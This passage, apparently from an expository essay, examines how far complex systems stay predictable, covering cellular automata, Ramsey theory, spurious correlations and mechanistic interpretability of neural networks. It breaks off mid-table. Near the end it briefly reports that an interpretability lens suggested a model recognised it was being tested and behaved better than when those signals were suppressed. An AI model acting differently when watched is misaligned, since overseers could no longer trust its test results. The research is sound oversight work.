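Zwirn and Delahaye's definition compares how the work grows as $n$ increases without limit, so it guarantees little about small $n$. Suppose somebody uses method B so inefficiently that each doubling takes 100 operations. Method A then needs less work for the first nine generations, but B needs less from the tenth onward and far less in the long run. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility in this sense guarantees unpredictability only as time approaches infinity. This is right about the guarantee, but for some irreducible systems the limit on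 prediction might matter almost immediately.

The requirement of perfect precision is the easiest to give up. The best seating plan for a large wedding may be too hard to compute, but a fast program can find one that separates most of the guests who dislike each other. Weather forecasters likewise score their predictions by how close they came to what happened. On one common scale, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Suppose two forecasters are each right on six days out of ten, but one is 60 per cent confident every day and the other 90 per cent. The first scores 0.48 and the second 0.66, which is worse because she was right less often than her confidence implied.

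Tabatabaei Ghomi says irreducibility doesn't stop a genius from predicting very accurately where a pinball will be. Chaos might, but that is a problem of measurement rather than computation. An automaton doesn't have this measurement problem because anyone can copy its starting row exactly.

His argument shows that people might be able to predict some aspects of an irreducible system, but not that they always can.

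### Looking at blocks instead of cells

Physicists often predict a system by coarse-graining it, which means describing it by grouped or averaged quantities and dropping the detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) tried this systematically on the elementary automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on one lane. Each cell of the road contains a 1 for a car or a 0 for an empty space, and at each step a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. If we divide the road into pairs of cells and record only whether each pair contains no cars, one car or two, a new rule with three symbols predicts exactly how these counts change. It shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where it is jammed, but not what each car does.

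In general, Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and choose a function $P$ that replaces each block with one symbol. They then look for a new rule $B$ that does in one step what the original rule $A$ does in $N$ steps. For every starting row $a$,

$$P(A^N(a)) = B(P(a)).$$

So running the original automaton and then simplifying the result must give the same outcome as simplifying the starting row and then running the new automaton.

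The output of rule 146 looks random. The rule gives 1 for the patterns 111, 100 and 001, and 0 for the rest. If we group the cells into blocks of three and replace each block with 1 if it is 111 and 0 otherwise, the simplified system follows rule 128, which gives 1 only for 111. One step of rule 128 matches three steps of rule 146. For example, suppose the starting blocks are 111, 111 and 110. After three steps of rule 146, the middle block is 110, which counts as 0. If we simplify first, the blocks become 1, 1 and 0, and one step of rule 128 also gives 0 in the middle. The two results agree for all 512 possible sets of three blocks.

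This works even though the discarded details matter. Changing one cell inside a block can change the pattern of rule 146 over a wider and wider area, but the whole simplified pattern stays the same as long as the simplified starting row does.

However, the simplified pattern contains very little information. If coin tosses determine the starting row, one block in eight is 111. That falls to one in 512 after three steps of rule 146 and one in 32,768 after six. From then on, the new rule correctly predicts that almost no block will be 111, but it doesn't predict which of the other seven patterns a block will have.

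### What happened to rule 110?

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rule 110. They said rule 110 was the only elementary rule anyone had proved irreducible, so it was the most important case.

One way to simplify rule 110 is to group its cells into blocks of five. The pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never again. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 0 only if it and its two neighbours read 111, 100 or 000. The only five cells that produce 010 are therefore 11100. For the fourth digit produced to be 1, the sixth cell must be 1. The fifth digit is then also 1, because 010 and 011 both give 1, whereas the pattern needs a 0 there. If we replace each 01010 block with 1 and every other block with 0, the simplified row is all zeros after one step and stays that way.

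This prediction about an irreducible system is correct for all time, and people can understand why. It is also nearly useless, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. Later accounts make it sound more impressive. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) says rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system" without mentioning that nothing happens in the simpler system. Tabatabaei Ghomi goes further and writes that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view, however one defines it, but the experiments don't support that as a general claim.

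Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), looked for better simplifications of rule 110. With blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible symbols without losing anything that matters in the long run, but the resulting automaton was as complex as the original. They also found that larger blocks have more patterns that can never appear after the first few steps. With blocks of 21 cells, leaving these patterns out reduces the rule's table to about 3 per cent of its full size. This saves a good deal of memory and work, but it doesn't let anyone jump ahead to an arbitrary step.

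They had more success with Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's universal automaton, which has 14 symbols. Its designers had left some entries in its table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in with the instruction to leave the cell unchanged. They could then predict three kinds of lasting structure in the pattern while ignoring everything more complicated. So a universal computer can have predictable aspects more interesting than a missing pattern, at least if someone chooses the rule with that in mind.

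### The rules that nobody could simplify

The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions that swap 0 and 1. In 2006 Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed only because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. They had good reason to think that large blocks make simplification easier. With blocks of seven cells, the table of an elementary rule has about two million entries, but a short program can generate them all from the original eight digits. The table therefore has very low Kolmogorov complexity for its size and is full of regularities. In tests on thousands of random automata, the proportion they could simplify approached 100 per cent as the blocks got larger. They call this strong experimental evidence but not a proof.

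Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of up to seven cells. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, ways to replace each seven-cell block with 0 or 1. Testing one per millisecond would take about $10^{28}$ years, but their program could rule out most of them in large groups. On an ordinary laptop, it found every way to turn one elementary rule into another at these block sizes. This produced 56 new simplifications, but none for the same 16 rules. Song and Grochow say it is still an open question whether those rules can be coarse-grained at all.

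We have a reason to doubt that bigger blocks will help much with these rules. Many of the simplifications in the 2006 tests relied on missing patterns, like 01010 in rule 110. Rule 30 has none, because changing the left-hand cell in its table always changes the result. Given any pattern, we can therefore choose the last two cells of the previous row freely and work out the others one at a time from right to left, so every pattern can arise in exactly four ways. The same argument, starting from one end or the other, works for all 16 rules. They might still simplify in a different way, as rule 90 does, but we can't learn anything about them from the tests based on missing patterns.

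The same fact about rule 30 leads to a prediction. If coin tosses fill the starting row, all patterns of a given length are equally likely. Since each pattern can arise in exactly four ways, all patterns are equally likely in the next row too, and so in every later row. About half the cells of a long row will therefore be 1s at step one million, just as at the start. People can predict this average without running the automaton, explain it, and say how a different rule would change it. Under rule 128, for example, almost all the 1s would soon disappear.

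So rule 30 is not a counterexample to the remainder claim, even if nobody can coarse-grain it. Israeli and Goldenfeld required a new rule that is exactly right for every starting row, which excludes statements about averages. But this average is little help in predicting a particular cell, which is still as hard to guess as a coin toss.

### Hayek's classifying machine

Friedrich Hayek reached a similar view of minds and economies from a different starting point. In his 1952 book *The Sensory Order*, he argued that any apparatus that classifies things must be more complex than the things it classifies. He concluded that a human brain could never fully explain a human brain, since it would have to be more complex than itself.

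The idea behind the premise is roughly that a sorting machine needs a different response for each class. To sort objects by ten yes-or-no properties, it needs 1,024 possible responses, one for each combination.

Hayek thought people could still understand how a kind of system works without knowing enough to predict each detail. He called this an explanation of the principle, and it allows people to predict patterns. His main example, in a 1964 essay on complex phenomena, was Darwin's theory. We can't use it to predict which species will appear, but it does rule out horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings.

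Economics also has many examples. If a government caps the price of bread well below what customers would pay and what bakers need to charge, an economist can predict empty shelves, though not which shop will run out first on Tuesday. She can also explain the shortage and say that the shelves would fill up again if the government removed the cap. Her explanation passes the what-if test, so she understands the shortage as well as predicting it.

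Hayek's premise that a classifier must be more complex than what it classifies is too strong. A thermostat classifies rooms as too cold or warm enough, and it is much simpler than a room with people in it. Hayek's argument requires a machine that distinguishes every possible state of an object. Such a machine must have at least as many states as the object, because otherwise it would respond to two different states in the same way, but it need not have more. This reasoning also assumes that the machine takes in the whole object at once. A program that reads a million-digit number one digit at a time can tell whether the number is divisible by 3 while remembering only which of three remainders it has reached.

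Simple machines can do far more with paper or extra memory. Wolfram reports that a Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal. Its table has only six entries, but with enough tape and time it can simulate machines with much longer tables.

Legg's theorem is the closest thing to a proved version of the premise. Legg proved that only a complex predictor can learn to predict every sequence up to a high Kolmogorov complexity, though a simple one can learn some of them. So a mind may need to be very complex to predict everything up to a certain complexity, but much less complex to predict one particular brain or economy.

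Hayek's conclusion about economies doesn't depend on the premise. In 1945 he had already supported that conclusion with a better argument, that nobody can collect the necessary facts. They are scattered among millions of people, many of whom couldn't put what they know into words, and they change before anyone could write them all down. A planner with a much larger brain would have the same problem. The argument explains why people can't predict the particulars of an economy, but it doesn't show that every complex system has a pattern they can predict.

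## Does mathematics guarantee some order in every large system?

Half the cells of rule 30 stay 1s because of a special feature of its table. Theorems in Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics named after the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, show that any large enough system contains a pattern of some kind, even without special features. If such patterns were worth knowing, the remainder claim would be true of every large system.

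### Six people at a party

Among any six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. If Ada is one of the six, then the other five include at least three people she knows or at least three she doesn't. Suppose she knows Ben, Carla and Dev. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ada all know one another. Otherwise, Ben, Carla and Dev are all strangers to one another. If there are instead three people Ada doesn't know, the same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

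Five people are not enough to guarantee that three all know one another or three are all strangers. If the five sit at a round table and each knows only the two people next to her, the group contains neither kind of trio.

Ramsey proved, in a paper that appeared in 1930, that the same thing happens with larger groups. For any $k$, every large enough party includes $k$ people who all know one another or $k$ who are all strangers. A party of $4^k$ people is always large enough:

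1. Choose anyone. Keep either the people she knows or the people she doesn't, whichever group is larger, and send the others home.
2. Choose someone from those who remain and do the same again. Each round keeps about half the people, so there is time to choose at least $2k - 1$ of them.
3. Each chosen person knows either everyone chosen after her or none of them. At least $k$ of the $2k - 1$ are of the same kind, and those $k$ all know one another or are all strangers.

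The full theorem also covers relations among more than two things and relations of more than two kinds. For any positive whole numbers $b$, $n$ and $c$, there is a size $\gamma$ such that, however we sort the groups of $n$ members of a set larger than $\gamma$ into $c$ classes, some $b$ members have all their groups of $n$ in the same class. In the party of six, $b = 3$, $n = 2$ and $c = 2$.

Bartel van der Waerden had proved a similar theorem about sequences in 1927. Any string of nine digits, each 0 or 1, contains three equally spaced digits that are the same. Eight digits can avoid this, as in 01100110, but adding a 0 makes the first, fifth and ninth digits all 0, and adding a 1 makes the third, sixth and ninth all 1. For any $k$ and any number of symbols, every long enough string contains $k$ equally spaced copies of the same symbol. The middle column of rule 30 looks random, but it must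 contain a million equally spaced digits that are all the same.

Ronald Graham and Joel Spencer summed up these results in 1990 as "Complete disorder is an impossibility." In a literal sense, the results establish the remainder claim for any system with at least six components. Every such system contains three components that either all interact with one another or don't interact at all. People understand why, and can say what would change if there were only five components. But the same is true of a brain, a power grid and a heap of gravel, so it doesn't help explain how a brain differs from gravel. The theorem also doesn't identify the three components.

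The patterns can be very small compared with the system. Paul Erdős proved in 1947 that a party of $2^{k/2}$ people can avoid having $k$ mutual acquaintances or $k$ mutual strangers. With eight billion people, the method above always finds 16 mutual acquaintances or 16 mutual strangers, but some arrangement of acquaintances has no such group of 66. The Earth's real population includes far larger groups of mutual strangers, but we know this from facts about people, not from mathematics alone.

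### A million coin tosses

Coin tosses have a more useful kind of order. If somebody tosses a fair coin a million times, the share of heads will almost always be within 0.002 of one half. The number of heads has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}/2 = 500$, so a result outside the range from 498,000 to 502,000 is more than four standard deviations from the average and happens about once in 16,000 attempts. The longest run of heads will almost certainly be between 15 and 29 tosses long.

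Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but people understand how the average behaves. They know, for example, that in a hundred million tosses the share of heads would almost always be within 0.0002 of one half. If the coin landed heads 51 per cent of the time, the share would be close to 0.51.

The usual argument that most objects have no order at all is about short descriptions. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits. A program more than $c$ digits shorter than the string has at most $n - c - 1$ digits, and the number of such programs is only

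$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-c-1} = 2^{n-c} - 1.$$

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in $2^c$ can be printed by a program more than $c$ digits shorter than the string itself. For $c = 100$, that is fewer than one in $10^{30}$. Nearly every string therefore has no description much shorter than itself, although by Chaitin's theorem nobody can prove this of a particular long string.

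If understanding a string required a much shorter description of the whole of it, people could understand hardly any strings. But the lack of a short description guarantees a predictable average. Suppose 55 per cent of the digits in a million-digit binary string are 1s. A program could go through all the strings of that length with exactly that many 1s in numerical order and print the one at a given place in the list. The list is short enough that writing down the place takes about 7,200 fewer digits than writing out the string. So if no program can shorten a string, close to half of its digits must be 1s.

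Van der Waerden's patterns can shorten the description of a string only if they are long. A million coin tosses usually include about 34 equally spaced tosses that all land the same way. A program that used this pattern to save 34 digits would need about 20 digits for the starting position, about 15 for the spacing and one for heads or tails, so it would save nothing.

The theorem itself guarantees much less than chance provides. Mathematicians have shown that 1,132 digits are enough to force six equally spaced equal digits. For seven, the general bound that Timothy Gowers published in 2001 is

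$$2^{2^{2^{2^{2^{16}}}}},$$

which is of no use to anyone with only a million digits. The true number is probably far smaller.

### Problems with no easy cases

Hard problems often have easy cases. A delivery driver has no trouble finding the shortest route if all the stops are on one straight road, and plenty of halting questions are easy too. But some hard problems do not have an endless supply of easy cases.

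A decision problem is an infinite collection of yes-or-no questions, called instances, each written as a string of digits. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's length, and P is the class of problems that efficient methods can solve. A problem is P-bi-immune if no efficient method can pick out an infinite family of its instances that all have the same answer.

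In 1985, José Balcázar and Uwe Schöning proved that a problem is bi-immune exactly when every correct program for it is slow on all but finitely many instances, as Pavan and Selman report in *Bi-Immunity Separates Strong NP-Completeness Notions*. An efficient program that never gives a wrong answer must therefore output "don't know" on all but finitely many instances. The exceptions are unavoidable because a program can always store a list of answers.

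Here is one way to construct such a problem, in which "yes" is also very rare:

1. List all the efficient methods for picking out instances.
2. Go through the lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on. At length $n$, look at the first $n$ methods. Find the earliest one that picks an instance of this length and whose picks so far don't include both a "yes" and a "no".
3. If it still needs a "yes", make the first instance it picks at this length a "yes" and all others of this length "no". If it needs only a "no", or if there is no such method, make every instance of this length a "no".
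4. Every method that picks infinitely many instances eventually gets its turn, so its picks include both answers.

This refutes one reading of the remainder claim, that every hard problem has infinitely many cases people can settle quickly and with certainty, but not the claim that every system has some coarse aspect people can understand. Someone who always answers "no" to this problem makes at most one mistake at each length. There are about $10^{30}$ instances with 100 digits, so she is almost always right and can explain why, but she can't quickly tell which answer, if any, is wrong.

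The share of "yes" answers isn't always so easy to predict. In a different problem, a coin toss could decide for each length whether "yes" or "no" is the rare answer. Each answer would then be rare at about half the lengths, which is still a coarse aspect of the problem but a less useful one.

These problems are artificial. Pavan and Selman work out what would follow if NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer, contained a strongly bi-immune problem. They have to assume this because proving it would also prove that some problems in NP have no efficient solution, and whether such problems exist is one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

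### Correlations that mean nothing

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves", and that correlations could replace theories. Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, use Ramsey theory to argue against him. Whatever kind of correlation someone is looking for, a large enough database must contain it, even if all the data came from coin tosses. So finding a correlation by computer isn't enough to show that it means anything.

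That is right, but the system may have to be very large. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017) restates the argument and accepts that the required size is "truly 'huge'". In a million binary digits, van der Waerden's theorem is currently known to guarantee only six equal digits at equal spacing, a pattern few people would call a law of nature.

Calude and Longo also make the stronger claim that the overwhelming majority of correlations in large databases are spurious. They define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and point out that nearly all long strings are incompressible and so count as random. But real databases are not a random sample of all possible strings, and the files people keep are very unlike random strings. Calude and Longo themselves cite a test in which compression programs shortened files by an average of 13.6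 per cent, and calculate that a random string of only 2,048 digits would have less than one chance in $10^{82}$ of shrinking that much.

Their definition is also too broad, because coin tosses have some tiny probability of producing any finite set of data, including the data that link smoking to lung cancer. It is more useful to ask whether coin tosses would be likely to produce a given set.

Large databases contain so many pairs of variables that some are likely to look related by chance, which is a simpler reason to worry about them than any theorem about unavoidable patterns. A database with 1,000 unrelated variables has 499,500 pairs. If each pair has one chance in 1,000 of looking related, about 500 will.

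Simple trends cause many false correlations too. The marriage rate in Kentucky and the number of people who drowned after falling out of fishing boats had a correlation of 0.95 over about a decade, because both fell. Any two quantities that fall steadily will be highly correlated. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that chance correlations are common between simple sequences but exponentially unlikely between long, complex ones. For example, two people who each toss a coin 100 times will get the same result on at least 75 tosses only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

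Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, address the problem Calude raised by trying to separate the unavoidable patterns from the rest. They use Adolph Goodman's 1959 theorem that, in any large party, at least about a quarter of all trios are either mutual acquaintances or mutual strangers. If a coin toss decided whether each pair knew each other, the average share would also be a quarter. A share close to a quarter is therefore unsurprising, but a larger one might be meaningful.

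They tried this on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress across 16 votes in 1984. When two members counted as similar if they differed on at most nine votes, 27.1 per cent of trios were all similar or all dissimilar, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 24.8 per cent. When the limit was five votes, the share was 59 per cent. But a strict limit makes most pairs dissimilar, so many trios will be all dissimilar by chance.

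The method can also miss real order. If all 267 Democrats had voted one way and all 168 Republicans the other, a trio would match only if its members came from the same party, which is true of 28.7 per cent of trios. With two parties of equal size, the share would be exactly the minimum that Goodman's theorem allows. Someone who only counted trios could therefore overlook a perfect party split that would be obvious to anyone who knew about parties.

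Napoletani, Panza and Struppa (2021), in *The Agnostic Structure of Data Science Methods*, defend data science as a coherent approach but agree that in its most general form it doesn't build understanding. A correlation can still help with prediction, as the London Bridge table did.

### Patterns that nobody can find

Some patterns certainly exist but are very hard to find. For example, there are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, ways to select some numbers from any list of 1,000 different numbers of up to 297 digits, but the selected numbers always add up to less than $10^{300}$. So at least two different selections must have the same total. Nobody knows a practical method that would always find such a pair.

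Finding a pattern can also take too much data. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, discuss forecasting without a theory, by finding a past day that resembled today and checking what happened next. Henri Poincaré proved that a deterministic system with a limited range of states will almost certainly return close to its present state. But Mark Kac showed that the average wait is inversely proportional to the probability of being near that state.

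Suppose a forecaster wants a match to within a twentieth of the range of each quantity she measures. If the quantities are independent and all their values are equally likely, one day in $20^D$ will match on all $D$ of them:

| Quantities that must match | Average wait for a matching day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days |
| 3 | 22 years |
| 5 | 8,800 years |
| 10 | 28 billion years |

A detailed description of the weather includes far more than ten quantities. The forecaster won't have to wait as long for a match if she compares only one or two of them, but she may then leave out whatever determines whether it will rain.

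Mathematics guarantees some order in every large system, but that order need not explain anything specific to the system. People may not be able to find it, and it may have nothing to do with what they want to know. Any stronger claim that complex systems always stay partly understandable would have to rely on facts about the systems themselves.

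## How much of a trained neural network can people understand?

Researchers can inspect and change anything in a trained neural network, but networks are still a hard case, because nobody wrote their parts.

The engineers who designed the 6502 processor knew which transistors were meant to do addition. The designers of a neural network choose the number of units and how they connect, but training sets the weights, so nobody decides what each unit will do. On Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare AI models to living organisms for this reason.

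A single unit can also respond to several things that seem to have nothing to do with each other. One explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a network has two units and three concepts:

| What the text is about | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 |
| bridges | −0.5 | 0.87 |
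| taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 reacts to every concept, so a researcher who watched only that unit couldn't say what it was for. But the rest of the network can detect cats by checking whether unit 1 is positive. This works even if the text is about both cats and bridges, because the values add up to 0.5 for unit 1 and 0.87 for unit 2. It fails only when all three concepts appear together and cancel out. If that rarely happens, two units can represent three concepts.

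### Addition on a circle

The best-known complete success involves a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 70 + 60 = 17 because 130 − 113 = 17.

They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

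Nanda and colleagues worked out how. To add $a$ and $b$, the network does the following:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $\alpha = 2\pi k a/113$, which the network stores as $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$. It turns $b$ into an angle $\beta$ in the same way.
2. It combines the two positions into the position for $a+b$, using identities from school trigonometry:

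$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma$, it computes $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$. This is 1 if $c$ is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The circle takes care of subtracting 113, because going all the way round leads back to the same point.

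A single frequency would barely separate right answers from wrong ones. For 70 + 60 with $k = 14$, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 17. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores 1.4.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the network. Its error grew much larger when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything else. Of the 512 units in one layer, 433 closely matched a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas didn't change the network's accuracy.

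Nanda and colleagues could also use the explanation to look back at the training. The circle method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before the network got any better at new sums. The network's performance on new sums then jumped as the memorised answers faded. Someone watching only its answers would have thought nothing was happening before the jump. Even so, the researchers couldn't have predicted when the jump would come.

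People therefore understand this network well by the what-if test. But it does only one job, using one circuit, and analyzing it still took a lot of manual work.

### Tracing one answer through a large model

A large language model does thousands of tasks. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Some of its layers process information at each token, and attention layers move information between tokens.

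In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing how such a model produces a particular answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the layers that process information at each token. It consists of units called features, and a penalty during training keeps most of them inactive at any moment.
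2. Look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For one prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. Drop the weak contributions and group similar features together.
5. Test the resulting diagram by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest substitute had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it to study how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", an answer it might have memorised. They found that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", although a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributed. When they replaced the "Texas"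 features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also found that features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began a line of verse that ended with that word. Suppressing those features or adding others could change the rhyme. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

Ameisen and colleagues examined how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the size of the sum, another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. So the explanation predicts which part of the answer will change, but not always what it will change to.

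These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The substitute for Haiku also had an average error of 21.7 per cent in reproducing the original layers' output. The substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model had an error of 11.5 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the smaller model's layers with the substitute, the most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time. The test was demanding because it excluded tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the substitute's results exact, but nobody can interpret the corrections.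 When they traced a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software, the corrections made up almost everything at the scrambled tokens.

The method also treats the attention layers' choices as given. If a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, the diagram shows that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain some of these choices.

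Even after the weak contributions are removed, a diagram often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. People can follow only simplified versions of these diagrams.

### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler. They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

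They then chose 20 simple tasks and used a program to look for the smallest circuit, or set of units, that could still do each task with every other unit switched off. They switched off a unit by fixing it at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers instead switched off only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task.

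In Python, a piece of text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. The circuit that chooses the closing mark needs only nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention layer later uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and other tokens as 0, two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made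 the same mistake. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because their explanation predicted a failure that would have been hard to guess from the model's usual answers.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They don't expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also examined only three circuits closely, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day's work on each.

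*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single mark. They call these results preliminary and acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

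### Words from the middle layers

A third method looks for something people can read in an ordinary model without explaining the whole calculation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their tool the Jacobian lens. At each token, every layer of the model passes on a list of numbers. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the list at the last layer and the same or a later token $t'$. The researchers calculate how a small change in the first list would affect the second and average the result over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

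$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying a list of numbers from the middle of the model by $J_\ell$ gives roughly what that list would become at the last layer in an average context. The model's final step then converts the result into a ranking of words. The top words are those the original list tends to make the model print, now or later.

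In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" at one stage of the calculation and "seven" at a later one, though neither number was in the sentence.

To find out whether these words affect what the model does, they asked it to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. In one case, when it was about to answer "Soccer", they swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and it answered "Rugby". They also split each concept's pattern into the part the lens can read and the rest, and tried the same kind of swap with each part. A swap counted as a success if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

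| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variation | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| The part the lens can read | 6–7% | 59% |
| The remainder | about 93% | 5% |
| The lens's own patterns for the words | not applicable | 88% |

The readable part is small, never accounting for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

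The lens can also reveal things people want to know about a model. In some safety tests, it produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised it was being tested. Suppressing the corresponding patterns sometimes brought out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before. These results support the remainder claim even if the claim requires that the part people understand matters to them.

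The method has the same weakness as Eddington's fishing net, because it finds only what single words in the model's vocabulary can name. It also misses some information that affects the answer. When the researchers asked the model to continue a story set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked when the story took place. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the lens therefore can't rule out that the model is using the information she is worried about.

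### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Researchers want a program that automatically finds the circuit for any task. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham prove that many versions of this problem are intractable, under the same assumption about NP-hard problems that van Rooij and colleagues made.

One way to understand a trained network is to find the smallest set of units that still gives its usual answer when all the others are switched off. A network with 1,000 units has about $10^{301}$ possible sets, so nobody can test them all. Adolfi and colleagues show that no method can find the smallest set efficiently for every network, and that for many such problems even finding an approximate answer is intractable. This limit applies to AI systems as well as people.

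They also show that some more modest versions are easy. Suppose we switch off the 1,000 units one after another in some fixed order. The network gives its usual answer at the start but not at the end, so at some point switching off a single unit changes the answer. We can find such a point in about ten tests by testing the halfway point and repeatedly halving the range. The units still on just before that point form a circuit that works and includes at least one unit it can't do without. It may also include hundreds of units that it doesn't need.

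These worst-case results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct. Trained networks might be easier, just as the shortest delivery route is often easy to find. A researcher also doesn't need the smallest circuit. Gao and colleagues' search program left in some units that hardly mattered. People then removed these by hand, and the resulting explanation still predicted the mistake on long lists.

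But the results rule out a general method that efficiently finds the smallest circuit in every network. They are also a reason to doubt a method that has worked only on small examples, since the difficulty may grow quickly with size.

### Several explanations for one network

A circuit that fits isn't necessarily the right one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network's internal activity, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

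A lamp with two switches shows how explanations can conflict. It is on when exactly one switch is up. Here are two ways that a circuit could control it:

| Explanation | First signal | Second signal | The lamp is on if |
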